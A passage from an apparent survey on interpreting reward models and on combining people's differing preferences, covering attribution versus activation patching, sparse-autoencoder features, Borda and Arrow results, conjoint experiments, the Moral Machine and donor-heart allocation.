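Each layer has two components that add something to the list. An attention component brings in information from other words, and a feed-forward component processes the result. Since $h$ is the sum of all these additions and the starting list, the score divides into one contribution from each. Suppose the list has only two entries and the weights are 2 and −1. If one component adds (1, 0) and another adds (2, 1), they contribute 2 and 3 to the score. This is component attribution. (A normalising step before the reward head makes real models slightly less simple.)

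We can also apply the weights to the unfinished list after each layer, to see when the preferred answer starts to score higher. In Skywork, the gap between two answers' scores reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM it happened earlier, on average between 64% and 78% of the way through, depending on the kind of comparison. Nadaf thinks this is because ArmoRM combines separate scores for different qualities. That is possible, but the comparison covers only two models. The ArmoRM measurement also averaged the model's separate sets of weights, whereas the real model changes how it combines them from request to request.

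In both models, component attribution ranked the last feed-forward component among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 comparisons of each kind tested. A natural interpretation is that this component computes which answer is better.

### When attribution and causal tests disagree

Nadaf checked this conclusion with activation patching. This method replaces one component's output for the preferred answer with its output for the rejected answer, runs the rest of the network, and measures how much the score changes. Below are the components whose replacement changed the score most for one pair of answers in Skywork.

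| Rank | Largest direct contributions | Largest changes after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layer 32 feed-forward, 5.60 | Layer 1 feed-forward, 30.31 |
| 2 | Layer 31 feed-forward, 1.90 | Layer 2 feed-forward, 11.53 |
| 3 | Layer 30 feed-forward, 0.91 | Layer 1 attention, 6.09 |

The late components contributed most but had almost no effect when swapped. Over all 64 components, the rank correlation between attribution and the effect of swapping was −0.445 for this pair. It averaged −0.256 over three pairs in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM, so attribution did not identify which components mattered in the swapping test.

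The two methods measure different things. An early component may add little to the score directly, but every later layer depends on its output. Nadaf attributes the small effects of late components to redundancy, meaning that other parts of the network can compensate for a change. But redundancy can't explain the result for the last feed-forward component, because no component comes after it to compensate. That component may instead contribute about the same amount to both answers, in which case swapping it would change little.

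The swapping test has its own problems. A change of 30 points is almost five times the average gap of 6.4 between the two answers in comparisons of this kind. Replacing the first layer's output probably puts the network into a state that neither answer would produce, so the size of the change may be poor evidence of how the network normally works. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) adds that swapping one component at a time generally can't show whether its effect would stay the same if an earlier component changed. Nadaf's correlations come from only one pair of answers for each kind of comparison, so they show that the two methods can disagree, but not how often.

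Nadaf also looked for directions in the network's internal numbers that correspond to concepts such as agreement or wordiness, and added each direction to those numbers to see how the score changed. In Skywork, adding more of the "agreement" direction raised the score in an almost perfectly straight line. Adding "confidence" or "hedging" did the same, even though those two concepts are nearly opposites. The directions may share something else that the model rewards, so we shouldn't rely too much on their names.

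### Features found by a sparse autoencoder

Each number inside a model usually helps represent many things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate them. It converts the internal numbers into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and learns to reconstruct the original numbers from those few. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable property of the text.

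Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one into a reward model called SARM. They trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama model, removed the later layers and attached the reward head directly to the features. The score is then

$$r = \sum_i z_i w_i,$$

where $z_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active and $w_i$ is its weight. The weights come from ordinary comparisons, so labellers don't have to rate each property separately. Because nothing happens between the features and the score, each term is exactly what that feature adds.

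GPT-4o then described each feature after reading passages that activated it. A feature it associated with calculation and programming had a positive weight, and one it associated with harmful advice had a negative weight. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of a feature related to safety, the scores of good answers to safety-related requests rose, and other scores barely changed. SARM scored 73.6 on the second version of RewardBench, slightly higher than a comparable Skywork model's 71.8, although it did worse on the safety part.

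The feature descriptions are less exact than the arithmetic. GPT-4o described one feature as being about ethical considerations, but the passages that activated it include a routine offer to answer more questions. If that feature raises an answer's score, the answer may be ethical or just polite.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, checked such judgements against people's. They trained a sparse autoencoder on an existing reward model and had both GPT-4o and people rate 500 features for relevance to safety on a five-point scale. The two ratings were the same for more than 80% of the features and never differed by more than two points. Shi and colleagues also picked out features whose activity differed greatly between chosen and rejected answers, and GPT-4o rated these as far more relevant to safety than randomly selected features. This makes the descriptions more credible. But a feature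 can be more active in chosen answers without causing their higher scores, so we would still need to change the feature and see whether the scores change.

### Separate scores for named qualities

Developers can also train a reward model to score separate qualities that they name in advance. Wang and colleagues' ArmoRM scores 19, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. It learns from ratings of individual answers, which contain information that comparisons lose. For example, two answers rated 1 and 5 produce the same comparison as two answers rated 2 and 3.

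A second network assigns a weight to each quality based on the request, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose an answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. For a mathematics question with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the total is 0.62. For a question about explosives with the weights reversed, the total is 0.38. We can see that the low safety score reduced the second total, which a single score would not show. However, the network learned to set these weights from labellers' comparisons, so the weights may reflect labellers' habits as well as what labellers think is important.

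The scores' names can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues found that most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so a high "helpfulness" score could partly reflect an answer's length. They corrected for this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, chosen to remove the correlation on a reference dataset. This correction may penalise answers that are longer because they contain more useful information.

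*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) uses a simpler method, averaging five scores to get the total. Each score therefore contributes a fifth of its value, whatever the request. This makes it easy to see which quality raised or lowered the total, but not why the answer got a particular score for that quality.

Individual scores may be unreliable even when their averages look right. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) examined pairs of answers that should have been about equally complex and equally wordy. The differences between their scores for these qualities were close to zero on average, but often not in individual pairs. The paper proposes training the scores for named qualities together with an ordinary single score, so that the comparisons used to train the single score help correct the others. This reintroduces the influence of whatever made labellers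 choose one answer over another, including reasons that none of the names describe.

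## Can one set of numbers describe what a population prefers?

Suppose 55% of a population rank three options A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. The 55% majority prefers A to both B and C. Now suppose we pool everyone's answers, as developers do when they train a reward model on comparisons from many labellers, and include every pair equally often.

If each person compares each pair once, A wins 55% of its comparisons with B and 55% of those with C, for an expected 1.10 wins per person. B wins 45% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, for an expected 1.45 wins, and C has an expected 0.45. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry utilities are about 0.99 for A, 1.52 for B and 0 for C. They rank B first and imply that B beats A 63% of the time, although B actually beats A 45% of the time.

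The fitting program is working correctly. As before, it matches each option's expected wins to its actual wins. An option with a higher utility has a better chance against every opponent, so when all pairs come up equally often, the option with the most wins must get the highest utility.

Ranking options by total wins is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. With three options, a voter gives two points to the best, one to the next and none to the worst, so each point stands for one option beaten. B is a defensible winner because nobody ranks it last, but so is A, because it beats each of the others in a majority vote, which makes it a Condorcet winner. Someone who sees only the three utilities can't tell that there was a choice between two defensible winners.

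### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the general version of this result. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the model, such as who is answering, what instructions they had, or a lapse of attention. If the hidden context is $z$, an option has a utility $u(a,z)$ that depends on both. The model has to give each option one number, and with unlimited data and equally frequent pairs, its ranking always matches

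$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} P(a \succ b),$$

where $n$ is the number of options and $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of all answers, across every context, that favour $a$.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10, mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2 units. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so a chatbot trained on them will stop mentioning it.

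If the 10 were a 2, the average effect would be a loss of 0.4, but every comparison would come out the same. So no method could recover the average utility from these comparisons alone, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this is true in general. The pooled ranking does match the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every option. The Pell Grant violates that condition because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about, say, application deadlines. Even if a majority prefers the option with the higher average utility in every pair, the pooled ranking can still differ from the ranking by average utility.

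The pooled ranking also depends on which comparisons the developers collect. In the opening example, B leads because it wins easily against C. If C makes up less than a tenth of the options people see, A comes first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same problem affects a language model trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In one of its examples, raising one answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, and collecting more data in the same proportions never corrects this.

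They also give an example in which an answer that nobody much likes comes first in the pooled ranking. One third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. Medium summaries still win just over half of their comparisons with each, because once a person is nearly sure to choose the summary they prefer, a stronger preference adds very few wins.

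Labellers who understand the rule can exploit it by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% in the opening example pretend to rank the options A, C, B, B's total falls to 0.90 and C's rises to 1.00, so A wins with 1.10. Voting researchers have long known about this incentive to misreport, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it applies to anyone who wants to influence a reward model.

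### The same problem in surveys of voters

Political scientists met this difficulty in conjoint experiments. These surveys show each respondent pairs of invented candidates who differ at random in several features, such as gender, party and profession, and ask which one the respondent would vote for. The usual summary is the average marginal component effect, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) still lists among the most common quantities that researchers estimate. Write $Y_i(x, x')$ for 1 if respondent $i$ chooses candidate $x$ over $x'$ and 0 otherwise. The average effect of being a man is then

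$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y_i(\text{man with features } r,\; x') - Y_i(\text{woman with features } r,\; x')\,\big],$$

where the average runs over respondents, the candidate's other features $r$ and the rival $x'$.

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that the effect can point the opposite way from the majority's preference, so a positive effect for male candidates does not necessarily mean that most voters prefer men. Imai (2020), in *Conjoint Controversy*, reproduces their example, which has five voters and four candidates.

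| Voters | Ranking, best first | Wins for the two men | Wins for the two women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Republican man, Republican woman, Democratic man, Democratic woman | 4 per voter | 2 per voter |
| Two | Democratic woman, Republican woman, Democratic man, Republican man | 1 per voter | 5 per voter |

Three of the five voters prefer the man to the woman within either party, and men win three of the four possible majority votes against women. But counting each voter's choice between every pair of candidates, men win 14 times and women 16. The average effect of being a man is therefore −1/15, which is the difference of −2 divided by 30 (five voters, two candidates of each gender, three rivals each). It is negative because the three voters who prefer men care more about party, so gender affects their rankings less.

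Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2022) replied in defence of the measure in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*. They accept the arithmetic and show that the average effect follows a generalised Borda rule. They argue that this is what someone studying elections should want. Real candidates almost never differ in only one feature, and the average effect is exactly the change in a candidate's expected share of the vote. In an election drawn from the five-voter example, a party that replaced a man with an otherwise identical woman would gain 6.7 percentage points on average. They add that a large share of people can prefer a feature that matters little. Most voters are right-handed and may prefer right-handed candidates, other things being equal, but handedness hardly ever decides a vote.

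Imai seems right to conclude that the two sides agree about what the average effect is and disagree only about when it is useful. A campaign manager can use the effect to choose a candidate, but a newspaper that reported it as what most voters want would sometimes be wrong. Abramson and colleagues favor statements about the share of voters who prefer a feature, which are difficult to support with the usual data. Each respondent sees only a few of the possible pairs, so Bansak and colleagues consider it infeasible in practice to estimate that share without a different kind of study.

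The average is also taken over the candidates' other features, so it depends on the mix of candidates, just as the average for reward models depended on the mix of answers. Imai warns against giving every combination of features the same probability without a reason. An average near zero can also hide disagreement. In a well-known experiment on immigration, an immigrant's country of origin seemed to make little difference on average, but *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) notes that strongly ethnocentric respondents may have stronger preferences among countries than less ethnocentric respondents do.

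In this debate, "intensity" means how much a feature matters to a voter relative to other features. A voter who would be devastated by the wrong result has no more influence on the average than one who hardly cares who wins.

### Why one person's utility can't be added to another's

To give more influence to people who care more, we would have to compare utilities between people. Choices don't let us do this, because the zero and the unit of each person's utility are arbitrary, as the earlier example of the two travellers showed. Using only rankings avoids this problem, but in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet four conditions. The rule must turn any set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. The group's ranking of A and B must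 depend only on how individuals rank those two. No single person's ranking may always prevail. The Borda count breaks the third condition, since removing C from the opening example changes the winner from B to A. Majority voting on each pair breaks the first, since it can produce a cycle.

John Harsanyi, another economist, started from utilities over lotteries instead. In 1955 he proved that if every individual and the group satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying one person's utility by ten and dividing that person's weight by ten gives the same group ranking, so giving everyone equal weight is meaningful only after someone chooses the units for each person's utility.

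Shirali and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for reward models. They divide users into types, each with its own reward function, and ask which ways of combining the rewards rank options the same way for every choice of reward functions that fits the data. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums (plus a constant) do. Ranking options by how well the worst-off person does, for example, can give different rankings. If option X gives two people utilities of 1 and 5 and Y gives them 3 and 2, the worst-off person does better under Y. If we add 10 to both of the first person's utilities, which changes none of that person's choices, the worst-off person does better under X. The average utility is higher under X in both cases.

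Shirali and colleagues then recommend the plain average. This can weight people unequally, because their model measures preferences in units of noise and assumes the noise is the same size for everyone. A labeller who picks one answer 90% of the time has a fitted gap of 2.2, and one who picks the other answer 60% of the time has a gap of 0.41. The average gives the first labeller's preference more than five times the influence, even if the second cares just as much and was less consistent only because they were in a hurry.

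We could instead use a fixed rule to put everyone's utilities on a common scale. Suppose the 55% in the opening example have utilities of 1 for A, 0.15 for B and 0 for C, and the other 45% have 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C.

| Recipe for each person | What it assumes | Average for A | Average for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst option 0, best option 1 | Everyone has the same amount at stake between best and worst | 0.55 | 0.53 | A |
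| Worst option 0, all options add up to 1 | Everyone has the same total benefit to spread over the list | 0.48 | 0.37 | A |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | Everyone's utilities vary by the same amount | 0.22 | 0.26 | B |

The people are the same in every row. The order of A and B can also change when we add an option that nobody would choose. For example, we could add an option D that the 55% consider as far below C as A is above C, and that the 45% consider exactly as bad as A. Under the recipe in the first row, adding D halves the majority's gap between A and B, so B wins.

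Some of these assumptions are more plausible than others in a given case. For the Pell Grant, it would be strange to assume that a wealthy student has as much at stake as one who can't otherwise afford college. But that judgement comes from what we know about money and education, and from a view about whose needs should count, not from the comparisons.

### Types of people

The simplest way to stop pooling everyone is to assume that the population contains a few types, each with its own utilities. If type $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the population and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, then

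$$P(a \succ b) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \sigma\big(u_k(a) - u_k(b)\big).$$

Shirali and colleagues prove that no single Bradley-Terry model can in general reproduce these probabilities. To fit the mixture, a program usually alternates between calculating how likely each person is to belong to each type and refitting each type's utilities with those probabilities as weights. Suppose two types are equally common, and a person has given three answers, each of which is, according to the model, 80% likely for the first type and 30% likely for the second. The probability of all three answers is 0.512 for the first type and 0.027 for the second, so the person has a 95% chance of belonging to the first type.

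*Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) applies this idea to a conjoint experiment on immigration and estimates separate average effects for each cluster of respondents. Respondents in some clusters strongly preferred immigrants from Germany to those from Iraq. The paper reports results with two clusters and with three. About 81% of the people in one cluster of the two-cluster version fell into either of two clusters in the three-cluster version, so what looks like one type of person may become two when the researcher uses more clusters.

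Finding types requires knowing which answers came from the same person. Suppose a population splits evenly on every pair among A, B and C. It might consist of two opposed camps, which rank the options A, B, C and C, B, A, or of indifferent people who choose at random. Two answers from each person would distinguish these cases, because everyone in the opposed camps who picks A over B also picks B over C, whereas indifferent people do so only half the time. Reward-model datasets often lose this information by recording each comparison anonymously. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that learning unrecorded differences between labellers requires comparisons among three answers rather than two.

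Even a little information about who answered helps. Shirali and colleagues pair each comparison with another by the same labeller and use the pairs to estimate how much the utility gap $\Delta$ varies between people. They then correct the predicted share of answers:

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta),$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap and $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of $\sigma$. An average gap of 1 predicts 73% agreement if everyone has the same gap, but only about 64% if the variance is 2. Without the correction, a program that sees 64% will conclude that the average gap is 0.58.

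The correction is only an approximation. Shirali and colleagues can find the policy with the highest average reward exactly if every type of user labels every comparison and there is enough data. However, their training method then uses only the comparisons on which all types agree, and they prove that no direct method of this kind can use the rest. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type, which takes more resources. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) goes further by giving each user their own hidden variable, so that the reward depends on who is asking. Preferences then don't have to be combined. This approach suits a chatbot's tone but not a decision that affects everyone, such as a speed limit.

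### A spread of utilities for each option

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep a single model but have it return a distribution of utilities for each answer. One version is the Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each answer. The other gives each answer a probability for each of several fixed utilities.

They tested both on a public dataset in which some labellers had been told to choose the more helpful of two answers and others the more harmless. They left out of the training data which instruction applied, making it hidden context. They also collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

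| Reward model trained on | Scores the harmful answer higher | Agrees with people on which answer is more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a distribution and a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is close to the bottom of an answer's distribution, so an answer scores low if some labellers would strongly object to it. The distribution alone didn't help, since using its average instead of the cautious score raised the failure rate to 32.1%.

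To measure hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the share of variation in utility that comes from differences between answers rather than from the spread around each answer. With the Thurstonian version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 for the two combined. The share was lowest for the combined data, so the measure did detect the mixture. But it can't identify the cause of the spread, because one careless labeller produces the same kind of spread as two who disagree.

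The model also treats the spreads of different options as independent. If half the population loves both opera and ballet and the other half hates both, the model gives each a wide spread. It would give them the same spreads if the opera lovers hated ballet and the ballet lovers hated opera, though a theatre planning a season would want to know which was true.

### Individual weights and group tendencies

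The Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors what a driverless car should do when it couldn't avoid killing someone. A visitor might have to choose between saving two elderly passengers and saving a child crossing against the light. A session had only thirteen dilemmas, which is too few to estimate how much weight one person gives to age, sex, species, obeying the law and the other factors that varied.

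Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, dealt with this by estimating individuals and groups together. They described each outcome by a list of features $f$ and gave person $i$ a list of weights $w_i$, with

$$P_i(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(w_i \cdot (f(x) - f(y))\big), \qquad w_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma).$$

The second part is the assumption that individual weights follow a normal distribution around the group's average $\mu$, with variances and correlations in $\Sigma$. This hierarchical Bayesian model estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from everybody's answers and uses them to fill in what one person's answers leave uncertain.

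For instance, suppose someone's own answers suggest a weight of 2 for sparing the young, with a variance of 1, while the group's average is 0.5 with a variance of 0.25. The combined estimate weights each number by the inverse of its variance:

$$\frac{2/1 + 0.5/0.25}{1/1 + 1/0.25} = 0.8.$$

After many more answers, the estimate would move towards 2. The model can also use correlations between preferences. If people who spare the young also tend to spare the law-abiding, the model can use a person's answers about age to infer their likely view of jaywalkers.

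The normal distribution is a strong assumption because it has a single peak. If half the population has a weight of 3 and half has −3, the fitted average is 0, and the model describes a neutral view as the most common even though nobody holds it. A hierarchical model with several types would avoid this, but the researcher would have to choose the number of types.

### Voting with models of individuals

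Noothigattu and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used answers from 1.3 million visitors to the same website. They fitted a Thurstonian model to each visitor's answers, with a weight for each feature, to predict how that visitor would rank outcomes nobody had seen. A voting rule can then combine the predicted rankings for a new dilemma.

Holding an election among 1.3 million models would take too long when a car is about to crash, so they first average all the visitors' weights into one summary model. They prove that a broad class of voting rules, including the Borda count, then always picks the outcome with the highest utility under the summary model. This holds because if the summary model gives $x$ a higher utility than $y$, any ranking with $x$ above $y$ is more probable than the same ranking with the two swapped.

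This makes the system fast but leaves the voting rule with little effect. The averaging happens before the rule applies, so it has the same problem of units. The scale of each visitor's weights depends on how consistently they answered, so the most consistent visitors have the most influence. If we instead combined separate rankings from each visitor's model, consistency wouldn't matter, but we would have to choose a voting rule. In the opening example, majority voting would pick A and the Borda count would pick B.

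Sometimes no option is preferred by a majority to each of the others. If a third of people rank the options A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. One can instead choose at random with suitable probabilities, here a third each, which guarantees an expected win rate of at least half against any alternative. Some developers train language models towards such a policy. But *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) observes that such a policy may give nearly the same answer every time. In the opening example it would always give A, and the 45% would never see their favourite.

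Cai and Zheng propose showing each user $k$ answers to choose from. A user is well served if they find at least one of these as good as a rival model's single answer. Cai and Zheng prove that a suitably varied language model can serve a share $k/(k+1)$ of users well against any rival, and that no method can guarantee more in general. That share is two thirds with two answers and nine tenths with nine. Like personalised reward models, this approach works when different people can have different outcomes.

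### Several reward functions and a set of weights

When the data are sequences of actions, we can infer a separate reward function from each person's behaviour and decide afterwards how to combine them. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) does this in two stages. It first applies adversarial IRL to each expert's demonstrations, which gives reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_m$. It then trains a single agent on $w_1 r_1 + \dots + w_m r_m$ and learns the weights $w$ during training. At intervals, someone chooses the better of two recent runs by the agent, and the program uses the choice to update a probability distribution over $w$, applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the weighted rewards. To keep the number of comparisons low, the program picks pairs for which either choice would rule out as many weights as possible.

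The aim is a Pareto-optimal policy, one that no other policy can beat on one reward function without doing worse on another. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) applies the same aim to comparisons from groups that disagree, and treats each group's preferences as a separate objective.

Peschl and colleagues tested their method in simple simulated worlds, with computer-generated demonstrations and answers. In one, an agent could rescue six people from a burning building or spend time at a fire extinguisher. The simulated judge ranked rescues above fighting the fire. After 25 questions, the agent rescued 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. An agent trained on a single reward function, learned from comparisons alone, rescued 5.62 people but spent only 12 steps at the extinguisher, even after 1,000 questions. The comparison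 is somewhat uneven because the first agent also had demonstrations and a hand-written reward for fighting the fire.

In another test, one expert helped people and the other cleaned floors, and both avoided stepping on vases. The researchers then gave answers that always favoured the run with more broken vases. The agent still learned to break fewer, because every combination of the two reward functions penalised breaking them. If only one expert had avoided the vases, the answers could have shifted the weight to the other expert's reward function.

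The reward functions need a common scale here too. Peschl and colleagues divide each by the total reward that its own expert's policy earns, but that total changes if a constant is added to the reward at every step. If an expert earns 10 over 50 steps, adding 0.2 per step changes no behaviour but doubles the total to 20, which halves that expert's influence for any given weights. The learned weights can make up for this, because a judge who dislikes the result will keep choosing runs that favour the neglected expert. But there is only one judge, so a single person decides how to balance several people's aims.

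### What each method lets us say

| Method | A statement it can support about the people in the data |
|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry model | B wins more comparisons than A against this mix of alternatives |
| Average effect in a conjoint experiment | With this mix of candidates, the feature changes the expected vote share by this much |
| Mixture of types | If there are three types, about 40% of people belong to this one |
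| A distribution for each option | Judgements of this option vary more than judgements of that one |
| Hierarchical model | The average weight on age is this, and individuals' weights vary around it by this much |
| Individual models and a voting rule | Under this rule, these people would choose A |
| Several reward functions with learned weights | This policy is close to the compromise that the judge preferred |

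None of these statements is an unconditional claim that the population prefers A. That claim is safe when everyone ranks A above B, and reasonable when a large majority does and the others don't mind much. The statements also don't show that people expect one another to choose A, which a norm would require.

### A current application: allocating donor hearts

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) use averaged preferences to design a policy for allocating donor hearts in the United States. Earlier surveys on organ allocation asked which of two patients should come first. The researchers argue that this confuses means with ends, and ask instead about results for the whole system. For example, a respondent might compare a system in which 67% of untransplanted patients survive a year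 on the waiting list with one in which 54% do but more patients get a heart.

Each respondent's utility is a weighted sum of six objectives, each scaled from 0 to 1. Every answer rules out some combinations of weights, and the program chooses the next question to narrow down the rest. Respondents needed about 40 questions on average, ranging from 17 to 74. The researchers then asked each person ten new questions. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of the answers exactly, or 80.0% excluding the cases that people had called too close to decide. Language models given the same answers and the respondents' written explanations didn't predict better.

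| Objective | Mean weight | Standard deviation between respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Share of patients transplanted within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplants for socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 | 0.08 |
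| Short distance from donor to patient | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Biologically disadvantaged patients are those whose blood type or antibodies make a matching heart hard to find. The mean weight for this objective was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Because weights can't be negative, that spread implies that most respondents gave the objective little weight and a few gave it a lot, so the mean doesn't describe either group well.

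The researchers trained a policy to maximise the average utility and simulated it on records from April to December 2019. It scored 0.441, against 0.308 for the current American policy and 0.466 for an ideal allocation made with knowledge of the future. Zilberstein and colleagues report this as 95% of the ideal, compared with 66% for the current policy. The order of the three scores is informative, but the percentages depend on where each objective's scale starts. If we lowered all three scores by 0.2, which wouldn't change anyone's preferences, the trained policy would reach 91% of the ideal and the current policy 41%.

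The survey also made less difference to the result than these figures suggest. A simple policy that always gives the heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life scored 0.430, achieving over 90% of the improvement without using any of the fitted weights. The trained policy did better mainly on transplants for disadvantaged patients, raising the rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients from 60.8% to 66.2%. The weights therefore matter most for the objectives on which the average is least representative.

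The average also depends on how each respondent's weights are scaled. Zilberstein and colleagues scaled each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1 before averaging them, and mention that one could make the weights themselves add up to 1 instead. Suppose one respondent cares only about years of life and another cares equally about years of life and fairness. If each person's weights add up to 1, the average weight on years of life is 3 times the average weight on fairness. If the squares add up to 1, it is only 2.4 times as large, because this method gives more total weight to people who care about several things. A policy that improves fairness by 0.27 would therefore beat one that improves years of life by 0.10 if the squares add up to 1, but would lose to it if the weights add up to 1.

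### Who did not answer

The researchers recruited 26 respondents for the heart study through academic communities. They compare this number to the number of large transplant centres in the country, but the respondents weren't a sample of those centres, or of patients, donors' families or the public. The researchers also dropped people who gave up partway, after about eight questions on average, and those people may have found the trade-offs hardest to accept. The study shows that the method works with real people, but it is much weaker evidence about the "human values" in its title. A policy for actual patients would need a different set of respondents.

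A large sample can still be unrepresentative. The Moral Machine's creators reported that most of its visitors were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties. With 1.3 million visitors, the average has almost no random error, but it still reflects how those visitors differ from everyone else.

Researchers can correct for some of that difference by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. In the Pell Grant example, if low-income students are 20% of the users who answer but 40% of those applying to college, each of their answers would count 2.7 times as much as a high-income student's. This requires a record of each user's income, and it assumes that the low-income students who answered are like those who didn't. Reweighting also wouldn't change the pooled ranking here, since 60% of the reweighted answers would still go against mentioning the grant.

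## How can a population's norms be inferred from what its members do?

A record of people's choices shows how common a habit is, but not whether they demand it of each other. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) uses two café habits to distinguish a widespread preference from a norm. Most customers put milk in their coffee, and most queue to order it. A model fitted to their behaviour would give both habits a high number, yet people object to a customer who pushes in but not to one who drinks coffee black.

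### Expectations behind the behaviour

*The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006), defines a social norm by what people believe and prefer. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies to a type of situation and prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people also need to believe that breaking the rule may bring a penalty.

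Brushing one's teeth is not a social norm by this definition, because people do it whether or not they expect others to. Bicchieri suggests testing whether telling the truth is a social norm by asking someone who always tells the truth whether they would continue if they learned that everyone else lies. If they would stop, their preference for honesty depends on what they expect of others.

A norm follower's ranking of the same options can therefore change with their beliefs. In one of Bicchieri's examples, two people each decide whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person gets 0 and the other gets 4. A selfish player always prefers not to cooperate. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation prefers 3 to 4 if the other player cooperates, but prefers 1 to 0 if the other player doesn't. If we fit a single weight for generosity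 to this person's choices, it will be too low for the first case and too high for the second.

Norms can also affect behaviour without anyone visibly following them. Bicchieri cites an anthropologist's report about the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and expect a favour in return. An observer counting returned favours would see few, even though the norm of returning favours is why the Ik worked at night. People may also follow a norm that most of them dislike, because each wrongly believes the others approve of it.

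Malle and colleagues point out that behaviour is especially poor evidence of prohibitions, because someone who obeys a prohibition usually does nothing an observer could notice. They suggest looking at what people give up by behaving as they do. Everyone at an ice-cream stand would rather be served at once, so waiting in line suggests a norm, while eating the ice cream does not. Reproaches are even clearer evidence, but they are rare where nearly everyone complies.

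### Paying people to report what others think

Economists can measure normative expectations separately from behaviour. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber (2013) described the dictator game, in which one person divides money with another who has no say, to a group of raters. The raters judged every possible division on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", and earned money by matching other raters' answers. A rater who sees nothing wrong with keeping everything, but expects the others to disapprove, is therefore more likely to earn the money by rating that choice inappropriate.

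Krupka and Weber convert these answers into a rating $N(a)$ between −1 and 1 for each action $a$. They then use the ratings to explain the choices of different people, who actually played the game. Each player's utility is

$$u(a) = V(\pi(a)) + \gamma N(a),$$

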